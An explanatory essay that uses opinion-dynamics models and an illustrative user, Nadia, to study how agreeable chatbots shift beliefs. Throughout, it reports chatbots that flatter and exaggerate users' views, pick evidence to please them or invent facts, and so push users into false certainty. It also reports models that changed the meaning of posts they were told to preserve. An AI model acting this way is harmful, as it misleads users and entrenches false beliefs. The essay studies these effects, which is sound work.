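The gain hardly matters when the AI share is low. At a share of 0.05, the value suggested earlier for a typical user's conversation as a whole, Nadia ends up between 0.20 and 0.24 whatever the chatbot does. Below a share of about 0.56, no chatbot can take her past her own anchor, however much it exaggerates. This is the most useful result in the table because we can apply it without knowing the gain.

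When the chatbot's share is high, where Nadia ends up depends almost entirely on the gain, or how much the chatbot exaggerates. At a share of 0.9, a chatbot that exaggerates by a tenth leaves her about where she would be on her own, while one that exaggerates by half moves her most of the way to the end of the scale. Someone reading the chats might not notice the difference between the two.

Suppose Nadia has no real view, so her anchor is 0, and her friends' average is also 0. If her opinion is exactly 0, it stays there. But each round multiplies any small leaning by (1-λ)wg, so the leaning fades if that product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With an anchor weight λ of 0.2 and a gain g of 1.5, the product passes 1 when the AI share w reaches about 0.83.

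At a share of 0.9, each round multiplies the leaning by 1.08. Nadia ends up at 0.72 if she happens to start at 0.01, and at -0.72 if she happens to start at -0.01. The growth is slow, taking about 55 rounds, but it leaves her with a strong opinion whose direction came from a chance remark.

That opinion is also very hard for her friends to change. If they turn against the closure and average -0.6, Nadia moves only from 0.72 to 0.67. If they go a little further, to -0.7, she slowly slides to -0.78. If they then return to neutral, she stays at -0.72. Under mirroring, each push from her friends moved her by a fixed fraction and wore off when it stopped. Here, a push has almost no effect until it is large enough to reverse her opinion. Only a lower AI share brings her back to neutral.

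This instability needs a person who is easy to influence. The product (1-λ)wg can't exceed 1 unless (1-λ)g does, and with a gain of 1.5 that requires an anchor weight below one-third. If Nadia's anchor weight were anywhere near the 48% to 83% that people in the scatter-plot experiments gave their own estimates, neutrality would be stable at every AI share. (Those figures can't separate the weight of an anchor from the weight of a current opinion, so the comparison is loose.)

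The threshold also depends on how the chatbot amplifies. If it overshoots the user's view by a fixed 0.2 instead of multiplying it by a gain, neutrality is never stable and there is no threshold. An undecided Nadia with neutral friends would drift to 0.04 at an AI share of 0.2, to 0.13 at 0.5 and to 0.51 at 0.9. It is unknown whether real chatbots amplify by a gain or by an overshoot, or how large the gain is.

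To measure how much a chatbot amplifies a user's opinion, someone would have to score the opinion and the chatbot's reply on the same scale. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) did this for a related task in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They gave nine language models people's arguments and social media posts on 13 disputed topics, asked the models to turn them into posts or improve them, and scored the text before and after. The models shifted the opinions despite instructions to preserve the meaning, mostly in a direction that depended on the topic, such as towards gun control and against atheism. Amplification would instead have moved each opinion further towards the writer's own side.

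Tsirtsis and colleagues then put a simplified version of this into the Friedkin-Johnsen model, with the AI altering what people hear from one another. Their formula for the AI's effect has a slope between 0 and 1, so it draws every opinion towards what the AI treats as neutral. They compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who never changes their mind. Because the slope is below 1, there is always exactly one resting point, and nobody's opinion keeps moving towards an extreme. If Nadia's chatbot had a gain of 0.8 and an AI share of 0.9, she would settle at 0.30, closer to neutral than with a mirroring chatbot.

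The slope below 1, like the gain of 1.5 here, is an assumption made for the mathematics, and editing a post differs from replying to its author. Still, the study is a reminder that real chatbots have their own leanings. On some topics, they may pull users away from their own side while sounding agreeable.

Averaging models also keep the weights constant, though people may change how much weight they give each source. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, which used online guessing and counting games, let a person's openness to influence vary from round to round. If Nadia tired of the chatbot's praise after a month, her AI share would fall and she would move back up the table.

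### Certainty needs a different variable

Like DeGroot's rule, these formulas leave out how sure Nadia is, although experimenters can easily measure confidence. In one experiment in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, 59 people answered general knowledge questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They then saw another person's answer and confidence, and answered and rated their confidence again. An averaging model can use only the answers, not the confidence ratings.

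Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, built a model around certainty instead. It concerns a claim that is either true or false, so suppose Nadia starts to wonder whether the council has secretly sold the town's car parks to a developer. (It has not.) If p is the probability she gives to the secret sale, her state in the model is the log-odds

H = ln[p / (1-p)]

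When she is undecided, p is 0.5 and H is 0. H is 2.2 when she is 90% sure of the sale, 4.6 when she is 99% sure, and negative when she thinks the sale is unlikely. Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale.

Two forces act on H. The first is Nadia's tendency to drift back to her usual view, which depends on r₁, the rate of drift towards the false belief, and r₂, the rate of drift towards the true one. The second is feedback from the chatbot, which is proportional to H. The strength of this feedback is the loop gain, a, which Ghosh and colleagues define as how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user likes flattery. The loop gain is therefore zero if the user is immune to flattery or the chatbot doesn't echo them.

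If Nadia is equally prone to both beliefs, r₁ and r₂ are both equal to some r, and H changes at the rate

dH/dt = aH - 2r·sinh(H)

For small H, sinh(H) is almost the same as H, so the two forces are roughly aH and 2rH. If a is less than 2r, her own tendency is stronger and she returns to being undecided. If a is greater than 2r, any small suspicion grows at first, but sinh(H) eventually rises much faster than H, so she settles at a fixed level of certainty on one side or the other.

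The condition resembles the one for an undecided Nadia with an amplifying chatbot, where (1-λ)wg had to exceed 1. In both cases, feedback has to be stronger than whatever pulls the person back to neutral. But the effect of a plain echo differs between the models. In the model by Ghosh and colleagues, echoing a 73% belief pushes it higher. This is the directional updating described earlier, and it is how someone would respond if they took the echo as new evidence. So whether mirroring alone can drive a spiral depends on whether people average the echo with their current belief or add it to that belief.

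Ghosh and colleagues add a term for outside evidence, whose strength is the authenticity of the sources times the importance the user gives them. If the evidence is strong enough, the false resting point disappears and the user moves to the true belief. The table below shows this for r = 0.5, a value they use in their figures, which puts the threshold at a loop gain of 1. The other numbers are illustrations calculated from their equation.

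| Loop gain (a) | Certainty of the false belief at rest | Force of evidence needed to dislodge it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 50% (undecided) | none |
| 1.2 | 74% | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 84% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.90 |

When the loop gain rises from 1.2 to 2, Nadia's certainty rises by 16 points, but the evidence needed to change her mind rises more than tenfold. A friend who judged only by how sure she sounded would badly underestimate how hard it would be to change her mind. The evidence also has to come from somewhere other than an agreeable chatbot. Ghosh and colleagues show that if the chatbot picks its sources to suit the user, the evidence term adds to the loop gain instead of opposing it.

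When someone already leans towards a false belief, a chatbot's agreement can strengthen it without having to pass a threshold. With r₁ = 0.6 and r₂ = 0.4, Nadia would be 60% sure of the secret sale without a chatbot. Her confidence rises gradually with the loop gain, to 68% at 0.5 and 82% at 1. The sharp tipping point occurs only when a person starts out perfectly balanced between the two views. Most people lean one way on most questions, so a gradual rise is probably more typical.

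Ghosh and colleagues chose all these rates and gains to show what the equation can do, rather than estimating them from anyone's behaviour. Nobody knows whether a real user's loop gain is 0.2 or 2. The model also leaves out friends, so Nadia's only protection is her own scepticism and whatever evidence reaches her. A later version by the same team adds human neighbours. Their paper shows that a spiral could happen under certain conditions, but not how many people meet those conditions.

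All of these models treat the chatbot's agreeableness as fixed. Another 2026 model, by Gallacher, lets it change. *Teacher Knows It Best*, by Ghosh and colleagues, describes the chatbot in Gallacher's model as becoming more agreeable as the user becomes more satisfied. Agreeableness and satisfaction then increase each other, which speeds up the spiral, and a chatbot can become sycophantic without anyone designing it that way.

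In Nadia's case, a slowly rising gain would have little effect at first and then a large one. At an AI share of 0.9, she passes her own anchor once the gain reaches 1.09. If she were undecided, she would become unstable once it reached 1.39. A chatbot that at first only mirrored her views could pass both thresholds with only small changes in tone.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that people preferred the agreeable chatbot, which gives some support to the idea that agreement satisfies users. There is less support for the idea that this satisfaction then makes chatbots more agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann found a flat trend in first replies, which is evidence against a feedback loop between companies and their customers, though they could have missed a loop within one long conversation.

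## When does a person stop listening to friends who disagree?

In the averaging models, Nadia's friends pull her harder the further her opinion moves from theirs. A round of conversation moves her four times as far when she is 0.8 from their average as when she is 0.2 from it. In bounded-confidence models, by contrast, people ignore anyone whose opinion differs from their own by more than a set amount, called the confidence bound, ε.

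If Nadia ignores opinions that are too far from her own, an agreeable chatbot can shift her beliefs until her friends no longer influence her, even though they still talk to her. In the simplest version of the model, her beliefs never move back toward theirs. Experiments give little support to such a sharp cutoff, though. If her friends' influence instead fades gradually as their opinions get further from hers, her beliefs do move back, sometimes very slowly.

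### Two models with a bound

Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, have everyone move in each round to the plain average of all opinions within ε of their own, counting their own:

xᵢ(t+1) = mean of all xⱼ(t) for which |xⱼ(t) - xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε

In Hegselmann and Krause's model, whom a person listens to depends on everyone's current opinions. This makes the model much harder to solve exactly than the averaging models, so Hegselmann and Krause rely largely on computer simulation.

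The group is small enough to work through by hand if it consists of Nadia, at 0.4, and her five friends, at 0.6, 0.4, 0.1, -0.1 and -0.5. (All the numbers about Nadia are again illustrations.)

| Confidence bound (ε) | Where the six people end up |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | one at -0.5, two at 0, three at 0.47 |
| 0.35 | one at -0.5, five at 0.29 |
| 0.45 | all six at 0.16 |

Clusters form because people who listen to each other move closer together, which can take them further from people just outside their range. With a bound of 0.25, the friends at -0.1 and 0.1 meet at 0, while Nadia and the two keenest friends meet at 0.47. The nearest members of the two groups started 0.3 apart and end up 0.47 apart. With a bound of 0.45, the sceptic at -0.5 is too far from Nadia to hear her, but hears the friend at -0.1, who hears the friend at 0.1, and this chain draws everyone together.

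*Persuasion dynamics* describes the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, in which randomly chosen pairs of people compare opinions. If their opinions differ by less than the bound, each person moves towards the other by a fraction μ of the difference.

new x = x + μ(x′ - x)

new x′ = x′ + μ(x - x′)

If ε is 0.4 and μ is 0.5, Nadia and the friend at 0.1 both move to 0.25 if they meet. If she meets the sceptic instead, neither moves. The outcome depends partly on luck, because an early meeting can move two people into or out of each other's range.

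Both models produce fewer clusters as the bound ε grows. *Hierarchical Consensus Formation Reduces the Influence of Opinion Bias* (2012) gives a rule of thumb of about 1/(2ε) clusters when opinions start evenly spread from 0 to 1. The scale from -1 to 1 is twice as wide, so the rule becomes 1/ε, or about four clusters for a bound of 0.25.

Molignini (2025), in *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks*, finds that large, well-connected groups following the Hegselmann-Krause rule reach consensus once the bound passes about 0.2, or 0.4 on the wider scale. In simulations where people had few connections, a few stayed outside the main cluster even when the bound was large. A person with few friends is more easily cut off from the group because there may be nobody in between to keep them connected.

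### A source that is always in range

An agreeable chatbot normally stays within Nadia's bound because it moves with her. A chatbot that mirrors her is always at a distance of 0, and one that overshoots by δ is always at a distance of δ. Her friends don't move with her in this way, so following the chatbot can take her far enough from them that they fall outside her bound.

Suppose that n = 5 friends all hold a fixed opinion of f = 0.1. Nadia starts at 0.4 with a bound of 0.4, so she hears all of them. In each round she also reads k chatbot messages, each 0.2 further in favour than her current view, and gives each message the same weight as a friend. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule,

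next x = [x + nf + k(x + δ)] / (1 + n + k)

At a resting point the next opinion equals the current one. Her own opinion then cancels out, leaving n(x - f) = kδ, so the gap between her and her friends is

x - f = kδ / n

The friends stay in range only if this gap is no larger than ε, which means that k/n can't exceed ε/δ. The AI share is w = k/(k + n), so the highest share at which she keeps her friends is

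w = ε / (ε + δ)

Here that is 0.4 / 0.6, or two-thirds.

| Messages per round (k) | AI share (w) | What happens to Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | settles at 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.64 | settles at 0.46 |
| 11 | 0.69 | loses her friends in round 4 and drifts to 1 |
| 20 | 0.80 | loses her friends in round 2 and drifts to 1 |

With five messages a round, she ends up less extreme than she started, but more extreme than she would have been with only her friends. With 20, she moves to 0.50 and then to 0.57. At that point she is 0.47 from her friends and no longer listens to them. Only the chatbot still influences her, and she moves to 0.76, 0.95 and then almost exactly 1.

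Increasing the messages from nine to 11 a round moves her final opinion from 0.46 to the end of the scale. An observer couldn't predict this from her first few rounds, because in both cases her opinion rises slowly from 0.4.

If the chatbot stops after the first 20-message round, Nadia is still within range of her friends and returns to their 0.1. If it stops after the second, she stays at 0.57 for good, because the only opinion within her bound is her own. In the averaging models, her friends always pulled her back once the chatbot was removed.

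She could start listening to her friends again if they moved towards her view, or if someone with a view in between brought her back into range. The chatbot, the only source she still listens to, could also bring her back. If it answered with a view 0.2 more moderate than hers each time, 20 messages a round would move her from 1 to 0.43 in three rounds.

Adding an anchor, the opinion a person would hold on her own, also changes the result. Suppose Nadia gives her anchor a weight of 0.2 and the average of the opinions in range a weight of 0.8. If her anchor is 0.4, the chatbot moves her opinion to 0.88, but once it stops she drifts back towards 0.4 and is within her friends' range after seven rounds. If her anchor is 0.6, as in the earlier examples, she drifts back only to 0.6, which is still 0.5 from her friends. The break is permanent only for someone whose anchor is already outside her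 friends' range.

### How far the chatbot can push

The threshold ε/(ε + δ) falls as the overshoot grows. Nadia keeps listening to her friends up to an AI share of 0.8 when the overshoot is 0.1, but only up to 0.5 when it is 0.4. If the overshoot is larger than 0.4, the chatbot's messages fall outside her bound and she ignores them. So in this model a chatbot needs at least half of the influence on a person to detach them from friends who all agree with one another. A mirroring chatbot never detaches anyone, because an overshoot of zero leaves no gap between the person and their friends at the resting point. If the chatbot has a gain of 1.5 instead of a fixed overshoot, the threshold in this example is 0.62.

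*What is the optimal way to lie?* (2025) finds a related result for a persuader who misstates an opinion to draw others towards a goal. When the persuader can win everyone over, the best strategy is to state an opinion as far from each listener's own as that listener will tolerate. An agreeable chatbot has no such goal, but it has the same effect if it overshoots its user's opinion by about as much as the user will tolerate.

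The half refers to the input Nadia still takes in, which can be much less than what she receives. If her five friends keep their original, varied opinions, then when her own opinion is at 0.4 and her bound is 0.4, she already ignores the friends at -0.1 and -0.5. With four chatbot messages a round and five friends, the AI share appears to be 0.44, but only three of the friends count, so the real share is 0.57.

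She stops listening to the friend at 0.1 in the second round, which raises the chatbot's share of influence to 0.67, and to the friend at 0.4 in the sixth, which raises it to 0.80. That is nearly double its apparent share of 0.44, though the chatbot sends no extra messages. She ends up at 0.92, listening only to the chatbot and her keenest friend. Without the chatbot, she would have settled at 0.37.

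Having friends with varied beliefs also makes recovery easier. If the chatbot stops at this point, the friend at 0.6 draws Nadia back into range of the friend at 0.4. She settles at about 0.50, which is most of the way back, although the friend at 0.1 remains just out of range.

The threshold is an AI share of at least one-half. The shares estimated earlier for a user's conversation as a whole are below that, at 0.05 for a typical user and 0.2 for a heavy user. On a question someone takes mainly to a chatbot, a share of 0.8 is well above the threshold. So if people do lose touch with their friends' views in this way, it should happen on single topics first.

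### A chatbot with one opinion for everyone

*Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that adds a language model to a bounded-confidence model. Some of the simulated people listen only to their neighbours, some listen to both their neighbours and the chatbot, and some rely on the chatbot completely.

Someone who listens to both the chatbot and their neighbours updates their opinion by Hegselmann-Krause averaging, which counts only opinions within a certain distance of their own, called their bound. The model adds two kinds of weighting. Each person keeps a random amount of weight on their current opinion, which represents stubbornness, and gives more weight to neighbours with more connections. If the chatbot's opinion is within the person's bound, it gets the highest possible weight, as if it were connected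 to everybody. If it is outside the bound, the person ignores it and averages only the neighbours within it. People who rely completely on the chatbot adopt its opinion at once.

Li and colleagues ran nearly 8,000 combinations of settings, 100 times each. In their best-known result, opinion diversity was 38.6% higher when everyone relied partly on the chatbot than when nobody used it. They measured diversity as the standard deviation of opinions, which averaged 0.370 with partial reliance, 0.267 without the chatbot, and 0 when everyone relied on it completely.

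A larger standard deviation can be a bad sign, since a town split into two hostile camps would have a larger one than a town with a healthy range of views. In one set of simulations, the spread was smallest when the chatbot was neutral and grew as its opinion became more extreme. Some of the extra diversity may therefore come from a chatbot with an extreme opinion drawing people with similar views toward it while everyone else stays put.

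The result doesn't carry over to an agreeable chatbot, because Li and colleagues give their chatbot a single fixed opinion and assume that users have a negligible effect on what it produces. Everyone who follows it ends up with the same opinion, and it can't influence anyone whose opinion starts too far from its own. An agreeable chatbot expresses a different opinion to each user, close enough to the user's own to influence them.

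People who rely completely on a chatbot can end up in full agreement or as divided as possible, depending on whether the chatbot expresses its own opinion or exaggerates theirs. If opinions start out evenly spread from -1 to 1, their standard deviation is 0.58. Complete reliance on Li and colleagues' chatbot, which expresses its own opinion, reduces it to 0. Complete reliance on a chatbot that mirrors each user leaves it at 0.58, and on one that exaggerates each user's opinion it rises to 1, with half the population at each end.

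Real chatbots probably do some of both. The language models that rewrote people's posts in the study by Tsirtsis and colleagues had leanings that depended on the topic. The fixed-opinion model may describe chatbots better on those topics.

### Does influence really stop with distance?

The permanent break depends on people giving no weight to opinions more than some distance from their own. People could instead weigh opinions regardless of distance, give gradually less weight to more distant ones, or shift their own opinion further from the speaker's.

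*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) compared these possibilities in two laboratory experiments at the University of Groningen. In the first, 89 students gave their opinions on 31 issues on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then saw another person's opinion on one issue, knowing nothing else about that person, and gave their own opinion again. They repeated this with new people and new issues, which produced 617 exchanges.

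On average, students moved further towards the other person the more they had disagreed. The relationship was close to a straight line, with no sign of a cut-off or a reversal. A person with a bound of 0.4, which is 20 points on this scale, should ignore anyone further away. But the fitted curve implies a shift of about 2 points towards someone 20 points away and about 13 points towards someone 60 points away.

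The second experiment had 100 participants and 850 exchanges between people who were in the laboratory at the same time. In half the conditions, the researchers tried to make participants dislike their partners, for instance by revealing that a partner had betrayed them in a game. Disliking a partner didn't make participants shift their opinions away from the partner's. But the manipulation was weak, lowering the average liking score only from 60 to 57 out of 100.

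The exchanges without this manipulation gave some evidence that influence declines gradually relative to the size of the gap. The fitted shift was about 5 points at a distance of 20 and only about 8 at a distance of 60, so it fell from nearly a quarter of the gap to about an eighth. Influence still didn't stop, and the shift in points never shrank as the distance grew.

In about 58% of the exchanges in the second experiment, participants didn't change their opinion after first seeing their partner's. In the rest, they moved towards their partner's opinion about four times as often as away from it. The smooth average therefore doesn't show how often people ignored what they saw. The next question is whether people are more likely to ignore opinions that are further from their own.

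Starnini and colleagues review evidence for and against bounded confidence. In an experiment by Chacoma and Zanette, people mostly kept their opinion, sometimes compromised and sometimes copied the other person. Their choice depended on the difference in confidence between the two people and hardly at all on the distance between their opinions. When Balietti and colleagues had people discuss the redistribution of wealth, participants converged more with a peer they felt close to. Starnini and colleagues count this as support for bounded confidence, but a person can feel close to someone who holds a very different opinion, as Nadia may with the sceptic.

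The type of question matters too. In the general-knowledge experiments in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, people were influenced most by answers moderately different from their own, and progressively less by answers further away. People have good reason to discount a wildly different answer to a factual question, since it is probably wrong. That reason is weaker for a question of opinion, such as the one about the town centre.

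*Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (Thompson, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison so far, fitting influence curves to 15 datasets, including the Groningen experiments, online guessing games, social media, prediction markets and voting in the US Congress. Its method allows for the possibility that a person ignored a source on a given occasion. Leaving this out can make influence appear bounded when it isn't.

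In every dataset, the fitted curve showed people moving towards the other person's opinion at every distance observed. In one dataset, no model of influence did better than random change. A curve fit nine of the other 14 better than a straight line, so influence often varies with distance. The cases that most clearly resembled bounded confidence were the US House and Senate, where members seemed to respond mainly to colleagues with similar positions. But these were records of behaviour, not experiments, and members with similar positions may simply react to the same events.

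One of the guessing games comes closer to isolating when people ignore someone. Thompson and colleagues estimate that a source influenced 81% of participants' changes to their answers when they knew it was right 80% of the time, and 45% when they knew it was right only 20% of the time. Even with the reliable source, people were more likely to keep their own answer if the source's answer was far from it. This looks like a probabilistic bound, since a distant opinion is less likely to have an effect but sometimes still does.

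There is little evidence that people move away from arguments they disagree with. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, recruited 199 and then 272 Facebook users in the Netherlands and showed them arguments about development aid and tax deals with multinationals. People moved towards the arguments, and more so when they thought the writer was ideologically similar. There was weak evidence that some moved away, but only when the disagreement was very large. In a simulation of social media based on these estimates, showing people more distant opinions reduced polarization.

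Tang, Snijders and Flache (2025), in *An Empirical and Simulation Investigation of Bounded Confidence and Negative Influence*, call the evidence for both bounded confidence and reversal debatable. Their fitted model includes some reversal between individuals, but in simulations it produced only low polarization overall.

### What a gradual decline changes

Suppose that the weight Nadia gives to an opinion at distance d is

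1 / (1 + exp[(d - 0.4) / b])

The weight is one-half at a distance of 0.4, and it falls more steeply when b is smaller. An opinion 0.6 away keeps 12% of full weight when b = 0.1 and 2% when b = 0.05. The table shows a rerun of the example with 20 messages a round, five friends at 0.1 and an overshoot of 0.2, followed by the removal of the chatbot.

| How a friend's influence changes with distance | Where the chatbot takes Nadia | Rounds until she is back within 0.4 of her friends |
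|---|---|---|
| Weight stays the same (averaging) | 0.82 | 1 |
| Weight falls gradually (b = 0.1) | 1.00 | 6 |
| Weight falls steeply (b = 0.05) | 1.00 | about 260 |
| Influence stops at 0.4 | 1.00 | never |
| Influence reverses beyond 0.4 | 1.00 | never |

Giving distant opinions any weight above zero eventually brings her back, so the break is permanent only because of the sharp bound. How long she takes to return depends heavily on how much weight those opinions get. The two smooth curves would be hard to tell apart in an experiment, because both give nearly full weight to close opinions and very little to distant ones. Yet one brings her back in six rounds and the other in 260, or six weeks and five years if a round is a week.

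With the smooth curves, the chatbot can still draw Nadia away from her friends' views if the friends' total pull, their weight multiplied by the distance, starts to shrink as she moves away. The Groningen experiments did not find this shrinking, so their results are closest to the top row or fall between the top two rows. That evidence suggests Nadia would come back fairly quickly if she talked to her friends again. But the participants were students reacting to strangers within an hour, and none had spent months moving away from anyone's views.

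Gradual decline has a similar effect on whole groups. Thompson and colleagues simulated sharp and smooth bounds on a network of the characters in *Les Misérables*, linking those who appear together. The sharp bound left separate clusters of opinion, while the smooth one left a single main cluster with a few stragglers. Under a smooth bound, a heavy chatbot user might resemble one of those stragglers, far from the others but still slowly approaching them.

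Influence can also fade with time instead of distance. Hegselmann and Krause work through the case of one person who never moves and another who gives them less and less weight. Suppose a friend stays at 0.1 and Nadia starts at 0.4. If the weight she gives the friend falls as 1/t from the second round on (a half, a third, a quarter), she still ends up at 0.1. If it falls as 1/t² (a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth), she stops halfway, at 0.25. So the friend may still win her over if their influence fades slowly, but not if it fades fast enough, even though she never stops listening completely.

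In the Groningen experiments, the more participants disagreed with someone, the less they liked them, even though they moved further towards that person's opinion. Participants could not choose whose opinions they saw, but outside the laboratory people choose their company. A confidence bound may therefore describe whom people seek out better than it describes who influences them. If so, the sceptic could still change Nadia's mind, but she might be less inclined to arrange to see them.

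## What changes when the chatbot's agreement comes with reasons and evidence?

The models so far represent everything Nadia hears as just a position. But a chatbot that agrees with her usually explains why, and a new reason can change someone's mind even when it comes from their own side. In models that include reasons, two people who already agree can make each other more extreme, which can't happen when people only average their positions. More surprisingly, a chatbot with a mild slant makes people with one-sided views more moderate in these models.

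### Opinions as a balance of reasons

Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*, model an opinion as the average of the arguments a person has in mind. Each argument in favour counts as 1 and each argument against as -1, so

x = (reasons for - reasons against) / (all reasons)

Suppose one of Nadia's neighbours, a keen supporter of the closure, can think of five reasons for it and one against. Her opinion is 4/6, or 0.67. Another neighbour has three reasons on each side, so his opinion is 0. (These numbers are again illustrations.)

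Both ask a chatbot, which gives each of them eight reasons they hadn't heard, five for and three against. Conlon and Schwardmann measured a supporting share close to this, 62%. The supporter now has ten reasons for and four against, and her opinion falls to 0.43. The undecided neighbour has eight for and six against, and his opinion rises to 0.14. If the chatbot had given the supporter eight reasons for and none against, her opinion would have been 0.86.

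The same advice moves the two neighbours in opposite directions because each new opinion is an average of the old balance and the balance of the advice. Slanted advice therefore moderates anyone whose own reasons are more one-sided than the advice. If a share q of the chatbot's reasons support the user, the balance of its advice is 2q - 1. This is 0.24 for the ordinary chatbot, where q is 62%, and 0.54 for Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic version, where q is 77%. Nadia, whose balance is 0.4, would become more moderate with the ordinary chatbot and more extreme with the sycophantic one.

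Advice also affects how much the next reason can change someone's belief. In the last column of the table, a friend adds two new reasons against the closure.

| Reasons at the start | New reasons from the chatbot | Opinion | Opinion after the friend's two reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for, 1 against | none | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 5 for, 1 against | 5 for, 3 against | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 5 for, 1 against | 8 for | 0.86 | 0.63 |
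| 3 for, 3 against | none | 0 | -0.25 |
| 3 for, 3 against | 5 for, 3 against | 0.14 | 0 |

The friend moves the supporter's opinion by 0.42 if the supporter hasn't used the chatbot, but by only 0.18 if she has had the mildly slanted advice. The advice has made her opinion less extreme and harder to change. Eight perfectly balanced reasons would also have made it harder to change, since any new reason counts for less among 14 than among six. So some of the stability that people gain from talking to a chatbot may simply come from knowing more about the question.

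All this assumes that the chatbot's reasons are new. If it only repeats reasons people already have, the balance of those reasons stays the same. But people also forget, and in the main version of Mäs and Flache's model, each person can keep only a fixed number of reasons in mind. A new reason pushes out the oldest, and hearing a familiar reason again makes it the most recent.

Repetition alone can make an opinion more stable without making it more extreme. Suppose Nadia can hold six reasons and has four for the closure and two against, which puts her opinion at 0.33. The chatbot repeats her four supporting reasons, so the two opposing ones are now the oldest. When the sceptic gives her two new reasons against, they replace those two, and her opinion stays at 0.33. Without the chatbot, they might have replaced two supporting reasons instead and moved her opinion to -0.33.

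New reasons from like-minded people can make an opinion more extreme. Mäs and Flache simulated 100 people who all started exactly at neutral, so nobody would have moved if they had simply averaged their opinions. Instead, they exchanged reasons. Each person started with five randomly chosen reasons on either side and talked almost entirely to others whose opinions matched their own. Some drifted slightly one way by chance, met others who had done the same, and picked up more reasons for that side. The population ended up almost entirely split between the two ends of the scale.

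The split depends on people strongly preferring like-minded company. When the preference was weak, every simulated group of 20 reached consensus, because people met opponents often enough to hear their reasons and pass them on. An agreeable chatbot is always available as like-minded company, and it can probably keep offering new reasons for longer than a friend could.

Mäs and Flache tested the idea on 96 people in groups of eight, who had to decide where between two towns to build a leisure centre. Each person started with two reasons for one town and one for the other. They exchanged reasons or opinions, first with people who leaned the same way and then with people who leaned the other way. Everyone on the same side started with the same opposing reason, so like-minded partners could supply new supporting reasons but never a new objection. In the model, the opinion of someone who learned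 two new supporting reasons would move from 0.33 to 0.6.

The experiment showed that exchanging arguments can push a group's opinions apart even when nobody tries to distance themselves from anyone. But its design made this as easy as possible. The design corresponds to a chatbot that never raises a new objection, whereas the chatbots that Conlon and Schwardmann tested did raise some.

### Reasons that people wave away

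Unlike people, the model counts every reason equally. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (Banisch and Shamon, 2022) uses data from 1,078 people in Germany, each of whom read seven arguments for and seven against one way of generating electricity. They rated arguments as more persuasive when the arguments matched the attitude they already had.

Banisch and Shamon added this bias to the argument model by making people more likely to accept arguments that support their current view. A balanced set of arguments then makes a person more moderate if the bias is below a critical strength, and more extreme if it is above. They estimated that the bias was below the critical strength for gas and biomass, but above it for coal, solar and wind power.

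*Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) describes the estimated bias as moderate, at about 0.5. On the same scale, a bias above 1 can keep a group split into two camps for a long time, even if its members don't prefer the company of similar people.

If the keen supporter accepts all five of the chatbot's supporting reasons but dismisses two of its three objections, she ends up with ten reasons for and two against, which keeps her at 0.67. If she dismisses all three, she rises to 0.82. The objections make her more moderate only if she accepts at least two of them. Banisch and Shamon note that earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether balanced arguments make people more extreme, and that the study that produced their own data found no such effect.

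### A chatbot that chooses its evidence

Weighing reasons suits questions on which sensible people can differ, such as the one about the town centre. On a question of fact, people worry more about how sure someone becomes of something false, such as that the council has secretly sold the car parks.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much evidence should change a belief. With Nadia as the user, each round of conversation has four steps.

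1. Nadia states a view, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure of the secret sale, she has a 70% chance of saying that it happened.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Each has a probability of 3/5 of pointing towards the truth and 2/5 of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot picks a reply. With probability π, it gives whichever reply will most strengthen the view Nadia has just stated. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
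4. Nadia updates her belief in light of the reply.

The chatbot in this model only supports whatever the user said last. It isn't given the truth or a particular belief to promote.

A naive user assumes that every reply is a true fact chosen at random. To her, a reply that points to the sale is 1.5 times as likely if the sale happened as if it didn't (3/5 divided by 2/5), so it multiplies her odds by 1.5. After n more replies for the sale than against it, someone who started undecided has odds of

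1.5ⁿ to 1

One such reply raises Nadia's confidence from 50% to 60%. Three raise it to 77%, six to 92%, and twelve to 99.2%. Her only mistake in reasoning is a false assumption about how the chatbot chose its replies.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted the conversations in which the user at some point became at least 99% sure of the false belief. They tested a chatbot that could invent facts and one that could only choose between the two true facts it had drawn. They also compared the naive user with an informed one, who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot works but has to infer how sycophantic this one is.

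| | Chatbot that can invent facts | Strictly factual chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | risk rises with π, reaching 50% at π = 1 | risk rises with π, but stays lower |
| Informed user | much lower risk, above the impartial level for π from 0.1 to 0.5, and declining from 0.6 | lower risk than for the naive user, above the impartial level from π = 0.2, and higher than with the inventing chatbot |

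The 50% figure comes from a chatbot whose replies depend only on what the user says and not on the truth. The user therefore becomes certain of whichever view gets ahead early, which is the false one half the time. With an impartial chatbot, the same user becomes certain of the false view less than 1% of the time. Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that invented facts at random rather than to please the user. It misled naive users less often than the agreeable one at every level of π above zero, so the feedback between user and chatbot adds to the harm done by the false facts.

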